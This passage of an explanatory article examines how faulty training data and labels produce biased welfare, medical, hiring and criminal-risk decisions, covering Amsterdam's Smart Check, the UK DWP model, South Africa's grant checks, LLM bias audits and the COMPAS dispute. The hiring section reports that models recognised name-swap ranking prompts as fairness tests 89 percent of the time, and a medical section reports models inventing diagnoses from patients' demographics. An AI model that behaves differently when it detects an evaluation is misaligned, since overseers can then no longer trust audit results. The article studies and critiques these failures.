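| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Investigation-worthy (calculated from the rows above) | 47% | 60% |

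Dutch applicants fared worse under the model according to the measure in the fourth row. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more. Among those whom investigators had cleared, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The model also appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But it had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for.

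In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and investigations were about as likely to find something as before.

The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because sources disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no caseworker judgements to compare with the model's. Either way, the pilot gave the city no evidence that the model was better than caseworkers. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

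### Which data faults explain the results?

The excess of flags is the easiest result to explain. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population. This is sampling bias, and it inflates every score. Suppose that half the training cases and 7 percent of live applications deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. For an applicant who scores exactly 0.56,

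real odds = (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096

This is a chance of about 9 percent. A score would have to reach 0.93 to correspond to an actual chance of 50 percent. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have fixed this part of the problem.

The bias in the first test is harder to explain. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, warned that the model could learn to suspect an ethnic group if caseworkers had made more mistakes with that group. But when the city tested its caseworkers, they showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

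Selective labels could produce this mirror image. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 60 in each group have made serious errors. Caseworkers are quick to suspect Dutch applicants, so they refer 100 of them, and investigators find errors in 47. They refer only 60 non-Dutch applicants, and investigators find errors in 36. The error rates in the investigated files are therefore 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants, although the true rate is 6 percent in both groups. A model trained on these files will treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of error. The same reasoning applies to men and women.

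This explanation fits the published figures best, but the figures do not prove it. Nobody measured the investigators' own bias, and they may have judged migrants' applications more harshly, which would be label bias. Non-Dutch applicants may also have made more mistakes on the forms.

Selective labels probably also hurt the model's accuracy, since no caseworker had screened the live applications first.

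Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction in the pilot. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the gender bias also reversed, and the city never reweighted by gender. The live applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or staff may have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences.

Some of the reversal may be due to chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of them, a 22 percent excess among women would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, chance would be a poor explanation. Privacy law also prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it had to rely on totals calculated by the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

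### Officials and opponents

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check long before anyone knew how it would perform. The council persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

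Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, for whom bias would be hard to detect. The growing gap for parents partly supported his warning. His main objection, which better data would not resolve, was that a government should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

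Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model didn't discriminate. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, later ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, asked what else the money could have paid for.

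Loek Berkers, a data scientist on Amsterdam's project, pointed out that stopping it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found to be biased. His criticism is fair given what happened next, when the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. But it doesn't address the Participation Council's objections, because the council's members had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

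### Rotterdam's earlier model

Amsterdam had avoided some obvious mistakes that Rotterdam made. Rotterdam, which has about 30,000 welfare recipients, had used machine learning since 2017 to help choose whom to investigate (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The inputs included recipients' mental health history, relationships and languages, and *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also from Lighthouse Reports, lists clothing and fluency in Dutch as well.

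A caseworker's impression of someone's clothes is a poor feature because it can reflect the caseworker as much as the client. According to an answer in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, Rotterdam's audit office identified spoken language ability as a feature that can indirectly reveal a person's origin. The city replied that its internal auditors had approved the precautions against bias and that the inputs excluded protected characteristics such as nationality.

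That defence is weak, because other features can act as proxies for nationality. Rotterdam also told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city eventually suspended the model. Amsterdam removed such inputs and tested for bias, but its attempt still failed, so choosing features carefully was not enough.

### How the UK tests its model

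The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since May 2022, a model has flagged requests that look fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

The department was slow to publish its tests for bias. Campaigners used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as the Public Law Project reported in *DWP needs to assess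 bias in its automated systems says committee*.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. Staff review every request that the model marks as high risk and decide whether to pay. They do not see the score and are not told that the model made the referral. They also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, which is a strength because it shows the department some of what the model misses.

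The assessment measures how often the model refers a group's requests and how often staff refuse payment after a referral, then divides each rate by the same rate for a comparison group. The department calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
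| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling than the striking figure for those over 65, who made only 0.1 percent of the requests because few people that age can claim Universal Credit. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and referrals of the older group were much less likely to end in refusal.

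DWP treats a result as good if both ratios lie on the same side of 1. This rule is too generous. Couples pass because both their ratios are below 1, but the model referred them almost as often as single people (0.83), while staff refused them only about a quarter as often after a referral (0.24). A referred couple was therefore much more likely to be a false alarm than a referred single person. Per request scored, referrals of couples led to about a fifth as many refusals (0.83 × 0.24 = 0.20). People who reported an illness pass in the same way, although staff refused them only about half as often after a referral.

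Under the rule, the results for non-UK nationals are a problem because the model referred them more often but staff did not refuse them more often. Their referrals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, which is reassuring by one standard but not by Amsterdam's. If two groups' referrals are equally accurate and the model refers one group 2.27 times as often, it also wrongly refers 2.27 times as large a share of that group.

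Age was the only legally protected characteristic the assessment could measure. It could not cover race, sex or disability because DWP requires usable answers from at least 70 percent of claimants before it analyses a characteristic, and too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. The assessment also counted a referral as "correct" if an employee refused the claim, although employees can be wrong.

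DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and kept the model running, but said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random checks, and that legitimate claimants it flags typically wait one extra day.

The direct savings are small. DWP told MPs in December 2025 that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, when staff rejected about 7,000 requests. The department paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. It credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud.

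### Choosing which claims to review

Advances are a small part of Universal Credit, and the department has been developing models for other uses. In October 2025 it had one model in use and four in development or testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

A year later the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In a reply of 22 October, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Lilian Greenwood said for the department that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. She gave none of the figures. Her answer is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests for early payment to staff for review, but it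 does not mention those referrals.

By 19 November the department was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a check on claims at risk of being incorrect. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the department's statement that staff would make all the decisions. The model can be compared with the existing reviews, which found mistakes in 20 percent of the claims they covered in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office. If the department trains the model on those reviews, the model will learn only from claims that someone had already chosen to check, as Amsterdam's did.

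### South Africa's fixed rules

Bad data can cause the same harm without a trained model. In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about $23) a month, for people with no income and no other grant. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked their bank accounts and government databases. In many cases it went beyond decision support, because the regulations treated its result as final, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

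One rule counted any bank deposit as income. An applicant who borrowed money for food, or received a payment on behalf of a neighbour without an account, could look too well off to qualify. The rule used deposits as a proxy for income, much as the US health algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness. A fixed rule can't learn from biased training labels, but it still depends on its inputs, and it repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same situation.

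According to Gaffley, the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. The number receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some people who lost the grant may not have qualified under the new regulations, so the fall does not measure the error.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that they argue the databases wrongly exclude 33 percent of people and officials reject 99 percent of appeals. The state disputes their case, so these figures are one side's evidence. A high rejection rate could mean that the first decisions were right, but it could also result from appeals repeating the same checks on the same data.

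In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Judge Leonard Twala found the system inaccurate and also said that its design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people.

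The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The judges asked whether an online-only system unfairly shuts out people without phones, internet access or digital skills. They reserved judgment and appear not to have ruled by early December 2026.

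## Do language models carry these errors into their advice?

Amsterdam's Smart Check only estimated a single label from 15 features. Developers train a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. A hospital or employer can then paste in a patient's notes or a résumé and ask for advice on a decision that nobody specifically trained the model to make.

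Errors are harder to trace in a language model's advice. Obermeyer's team found the fault in the US health algorithm by comparing the label it was trained to predict, cost, with patients' illness. A language model's advice about the same patient doesn't come from predicting a single label, and asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

### How faulty data reaches the answer

Some faults come from the training text. Medical writing associates certain diseases with certain groups, and a model can learn the association without learning how rare the disease is. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a test in which a student, Siddharth Vohra, asked models about a medical image without including it. In 18 percent of cases the models invented a diagnosis based on the user's age, gender and race. Asked about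 a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77 percent of young Black patients.

Human ratings are also labels, so they can add errors of their own. If raters prefer a confident tone, the model learns to sound sure. If they mark down answers that seem prejudiced, the model may learn to favour the groups they wanted to protect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback distorted models' internal probability estimates. The effect of ratings on how models treat different groups is harder to establish, because outsiders seldom see the ratings.

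Language models can also repeat errors from the records in their prompts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested four small models on six cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the models returned exactly that number every time, and the other two did so in 83 and 61 percent of responses. If nurses record pain scores that are too low for some patients, a model that copies those scores passes the error on to the doctor.

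GPT-5 also accepted bad records. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one made-up medical detail into ordinary emergency cases, and the model adopted or elaborated on it in 65 percent of runs. Adding one instruction to the prompt cut this to about 8 percent. Such an instruction would probably help less when a file is incomplete, because there is nothing false to notice.

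### Changing only the person's group

In the standard test, an auditor submits the same case many times and changes only the words that indicate the person's group. Suppose the county asks a language model to read case notes and recommend whether to visit. The auditor submits each of 200 notes twice, once about a Mr Hall and once about a Mrs Hall.

| | Visit for Mrs Hall | No visit for Mrs Hall |
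|---|---|---|
| Visit for Mr Hall | 90 | 20 |
| No visit for Mr Hall | 10 | 80 |

The model recommends a visit for 55 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women. The 5-point gap comes entirely from the 30 notes on which the two answers differ:

gap = (20 − 10)/200 = 5 percentage points

Suppose the auditor also submits each note twice without changing anything, and 14 percent of the answers differ. This is the *noise floor*. Changing the person's sex changed 15 percent of the answers, so most of those changes probably have nothing to do with sex. There is weak evidence of bias in the direction of the 30 changes, since 20 favoured one sex and 10 favoured the other. If each change were equally likely to favour either sex, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10 percent of the time. With 2,000 notes and the same proportions, the split would be 200 to 100, and one at least that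 uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

Including a version with no name shows whether a gap between two groups comes from worse treatment of one or better treatment of the other. It can also reveal effects common to both groups, which comparing only the two would miss. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit, one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either name than with none.

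Some differences in a model's advice between patients are correct. A doctor who sees a 30-year-old with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy if the patient is a woman, and a model that ignored the patient's sex would give worse advice. To tell these differences from errors, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as a clinical guideline or the answers of doctors who judged the same cases. The model's advice should change only where the standard does, in the same direction and by about as much.

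A pattern in the data is not enough to legally justify treating people differently. US employers may not choose between applicants by race, even if race predicts performance ratings in their records. But if a benefit starts at 65, changing an applicant's age from 64 to 66 should change the advice.

The test has a major limitation. It keeps the record the same, so it can miss errors that come from the record itself. If nobody wrote down a villager's need, both versions of the note leave it out, and the model can give the same wrong answer to both.

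### Medical advice

Mahmud Omar's team published the largest early test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget. The models had to decide how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to order a mental health assessment.

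The team compared each model's answers with doctors' judgements and with the model's own answers for a patient with no stated background. *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (Healthcare Innovation, 2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. The models also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as having high incomes, while often recommending basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes.

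These differences remained after a correction for the number of comparisons, and neither guidelines nor clinical reasoning supported their size. Unnecessary care can harm patients. For example, an unneeded psychiatric referral can delay the right diagnosis. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced the bias in 67 percent of cases for one of the models, GPT-4o.

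All nine models date from before April 2025, but GPT-5, their first successor, did no better. When Omar's team repeated the test later that year with 500 cases, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups every time. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found differences in the opposite direction. It tested twelve models on 100 synthetic cases with 33 patient descriptions and a neutral version. The models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients with no description, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients with low incomes. The reversal does not prove that models in general have changed,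 because the study used only dizziness cases. The gaps shrank when the notes contained clearer diagnostic information. This fits the missing-image test, in which models filled a gap in the evidence with what they associated with the patient's group.

In pain care, differences by race and sex are now mostly too small for researchers to detect. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, which came out in October. The well-known commercial models they tested were older and smaller, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They presented each case with male and female patients of four races, either stating race and sex or indicating them through a name. Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases in Q-Pain, a public dataset on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown significant differences between groups.

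Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the usual 5 percent level. If identity made no difference, chance would produce up to 69 on average. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests across the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single model's results, and all six showed a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than asking the same question again.

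The result is firm for pain ratings, where the Q-Pain data rule out any difference larger than about a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. It is weaker for opioids, where the data can't rule out gaps of up to 16 percentage points in who is offered the drug when all the models are considered.

The recommended dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses and another in 93 percent. A clinician's reference answer was "low dose" for all 50 cases, although a higher dose may suit some of them. The second model treated the groups alike but may have given all of them poor advice.

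The pain study did not test homelessness, income or sexuality, so it does not contradict the findings on them. Young and Matthews also describe an audit of emergency triage in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. The effects of social circumstances are harder to judge than those of race, since a doctor might have good reason to consider homelessness when planning a discharge.

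### Hiring advice

Hiring tests show the clearest change over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidates for 6,006 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other had a name common among white Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

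GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Over 24,024 pairs, the gap is 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US firms. None of the later models significantly favoured white candidates, and most favoured Black ones. The table shows five of the models.

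| Model | White minus Black candidates, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after a correction for the number of models

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models past equal treatment and then, as methods improved, back towards it. This is plausible, but they had no access to that training. Companies also changed the training text and the size of their models. Of two Llama models released four months apart in 2024, the smaller favoured Black candidates by 3 points and the larger showed no clear gap.

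In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*) tested more powerful models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed only the names in job applications, credit files and emergency cases, and asked the models to rate, accept or rank them. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models selected 56 percent of applicants for interviews overall, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

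They also found a weakness in many earlier tests. When a model had to rank four applications that were identical except for the name, it always ranked them equal, but it did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a tie in such an obvious test about how the model ranks real applicants.

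Vohra and Ravikiran got round this by mixing names with applications of varying quality, after which only 2 percent of the answers mentioned fairness. They still found no clear difference by race, although their lending and emergency rankings could have missed modest differences. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group difference they measured. This error is also systematic. If an employer always lists applicants alphabetically, the same people get the advantage every time.

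A model's yes-or-no answers can also hide a difference that appears in its numerical estimates. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The average estimate was 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions with every model, whether it played a junior or senior recruiter.

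Part of the salary gap came from wording. The female version might describe an "understanding" professional and the male version a "technical" one. Words associated with men raised the estimate in all eight tests. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four when both versions used the same words. So a model that ignored names could still estimate lower salaries for women if referees or applicants describe women differently. These figures are a poor guide to what 2026 models would estimate.

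Realistic detail in the prompt may also matter. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. The null results from September 2026 come from short prompts, so an employer using a long prompt would need to run its own test.

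### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A user can ask a language model how sure it is, which would help if the number were reliable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 200 private multiple-choice questions and 15 models. They scored the answers with the *Brier score*, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

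A lower score is better. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of the questions right. If it always states 90 percent confidence, its score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. If it always states 60 percent, its score falls to 0.24.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25 percent confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the honest model in the example also scores worse than 0.1875, because the Brier score depends partly on how often a model is right. A perfectly calibrated model can score as high as 0.25, so only a score above that proves miscalibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, even though it was one of the newest models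 in the test. Its confidence was usually either near 25 percent or above 80 percent, and it was often wrong when its confidence was high.

The confidence that small models report can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. A better estimate may exist inside the model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers extracted a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal one made calibration four to seven times better. A hospital using a commercial model over the internet usually cannot make this adjustment because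 it has no access to the model's internals.

A model's confidence can still be useful for ranking problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give odds for each. On the 87 problems it then attempted, its odds had a ranking score of 0.714, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

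Mathematics and multiple-choice questions have answers that someone can check. Decisions about people are usually checked against records instead, so a language model's stated confidence could match the county's files and still be wrong about real need, as the county's own scores were.

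## How can these errors be found, and how far can they be repaired?

Auditors have to establish what the label measures before calculating an error rate, because most later tests treat the label as the truth.

### An audit in six steps

| Step | Data faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question the label | Proxy labels, selective labels | The size of the error |
| 2. Compare scores with an independent measure of the target outcome | Label bias, and selective labels if the sample is random | Faults that the independent measure shares |
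| 3. Check calibration and error rates by group | Sampling bias, features that mean different things in different groups | Label bias, and groups that the data do not identify |
| 4. Validate at a new site | Shortcuts, sampling bias | Faults common to both sites |
| 5. Run the system silently | Late, missing or outdated inputs, a changed population | How staff will respond to the advice |
| 6. Monitor it in use | Later changes in records or people, feedback loops | Errors among unflagged people, unless somebody checks them |

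Auditors can question the label without using statistics. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that auditors should find out who chose the system's objective, which alternatives they considered and why each proxy is supposed to represent the real goal. They warn that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy. In the county, an auditor would ask how people get into the database and learn that they need a doctor's referral. The auditor could then predict that the records miss people in villages without a doctor, but not how many.

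To measure the gap, the county has to estimate need without relying on referrals. It could send assessors to 300 randomly chosen people in each place. If 20 percent of the people assessed in each place need help, each estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points. The records show 12 percent for the villages, which is too far below 20 to be explained by chance. They show 18 percent for the town, and a sample of 300 is too small to confirm a 2-point gap. Assessors may also miss some of the same need that the records miss, for instance if villagers play down their difficulties to a stranger.

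The auditor can then check calibration and error rates in each group. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, add a check on ranking, because a score that gives everyone their group's average is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between people in the same group. They also warn that sample size distorts the usual measures of calibration error, which matters when groups differ in size. Suppose a score of 20 percent is exactly right. Among 5,000 people with that score, the observed rate will typically differ from 20 percent by about half a percentage point through chance alone. Among 50 people, it will typically differ by about 4.5 points, which an auditor could mistake for a fault in the model.

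Testing a model at a new site exposes shortcuts, as external tests did for Epic's first sepsis model. But a good result there does not show that the label measures what it is meant to measure. The health algorithm that predicted cost would probably have passed such a test at any US hospital where Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

In a silent run, the system scores live cases but staff do not see the results. This catches inputs that exist in old files but not at the moment of decision, such as a diagnosis code that a clerk enters after the patient goes home. It also shows how many cases the system would flag. Amsterdam could have learned from a silent run that Smart Check's threshold was too low, without sending anyone to investigators. Because nobody acts on the scores, the advice cannot change the outcomes used to judge it, but a silent run also does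 not show whether staff will follow bad advice.

Once staff can see the scores, the county should keep checking a random sample of people the system did not flag. Under its second model, 11 percent of unflagged villagers and 6 percent of unflagged townspeople need help. If nurses visit 100 unflagged people from each group every quarter, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 4 points after one quarter and 2 points after a year, so the county would need most of a year to be reasonably sure the difference is real. Monitoring also has to account for the effect of the advice, since a useful warning can prevent the outcome it predicted.

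### COMPAS and the impossibility result

The dispute over COMPAS shows why the third step rarely leads to a single conclusion. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly in decisions about pretrial release. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk". It then checked whether defendants were arrested again within two years.

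| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

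ProPublica stressed the error rates in the last two rows, while the developer, Northpointe, defended the tool with the figures for those rated higher risk. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows how these quantities constrain one another. Let p be the share of a group who are rearrested, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of "higher risk" ratings that prove right. Then

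false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a fairer tool had a PPV of 61 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent for both races. With the rearrest rates in the table, it would still wrongly rate as higher risk 43 percent of Black defendants and 26 percent of white defendants who were not rearrested, so most of the gap ProPublica found would remain.

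Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same rate of the outcome or the prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Call the average score of positives x and that of negatives y. If the score is calibrated, its average across the whole group equals the outcome rate p, so

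p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If p differs between two groups, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can all hold approximately only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not avoid it.

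Petersen and colleagues point out that a calibrated score can produce equal error rates, although many people think the theorem rules this out. The theorem concerns average scores, not the yes-or-no decisions that determine error rates. In an invented example that shows the difference, each group has 1,000 people, every score is calibrated, and the system flags anyone who scores above 40 percent.

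| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who turn out positive | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 people, all scored 80% | 320 people, all scored 50% |
| Not flagged | 500 people, all scored 20% | 680 people, all scored about 6% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |

The scores here are calibrated and the error rates are equal across groups, but a flag is right 80 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent of the time in group B. A judge could tell this from the scores but not from the flags alone.

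Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over another. When a person reads the score, calibration seems the better place to start, because without it the reader has a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Error rates are more useful for judging the threshold, because they show who is harmed by wrong flags.

The Broward data also contained an ordinary mistake. ProPublica meant to follow everyone for two years, up to April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 belonged in the sample. It applied that cutoff only to people who were not rearrested, as Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The sample therefore had a rearrest rate of 45.1 percent, compared with 36.2 percent after Barenstein's correction. False positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each is calculated among people with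 the same outcome. But if those rates stay the same, the corrected rearrest rate lowers the PPV from 61 to about 52 percent for all defendants together. ProPublica's central finding still holds, but anyone who used the dataset to estimate how often the ratings were right got too high a figure.

### Why a biased label undermines every measure

Both sides of the dispute counted arrests. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, arrest data make a group look more criminal if police are more likely to arrest its members after a crime.

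To see how much this could matter, suppose that police arrested every Black defendant who reoffended but missed 296 white defendants who did. This invented number would make the true reoffending rate 51 percent for both races. The table shows how COMPAS would then have performed for white defendants, depending on how it had rated those 296.

| Rating of the 296 missed reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | "Higher risk" ratings that were right |
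|---|---|---|---|
| None missed, as in the records | 23% | 48% | 59% |
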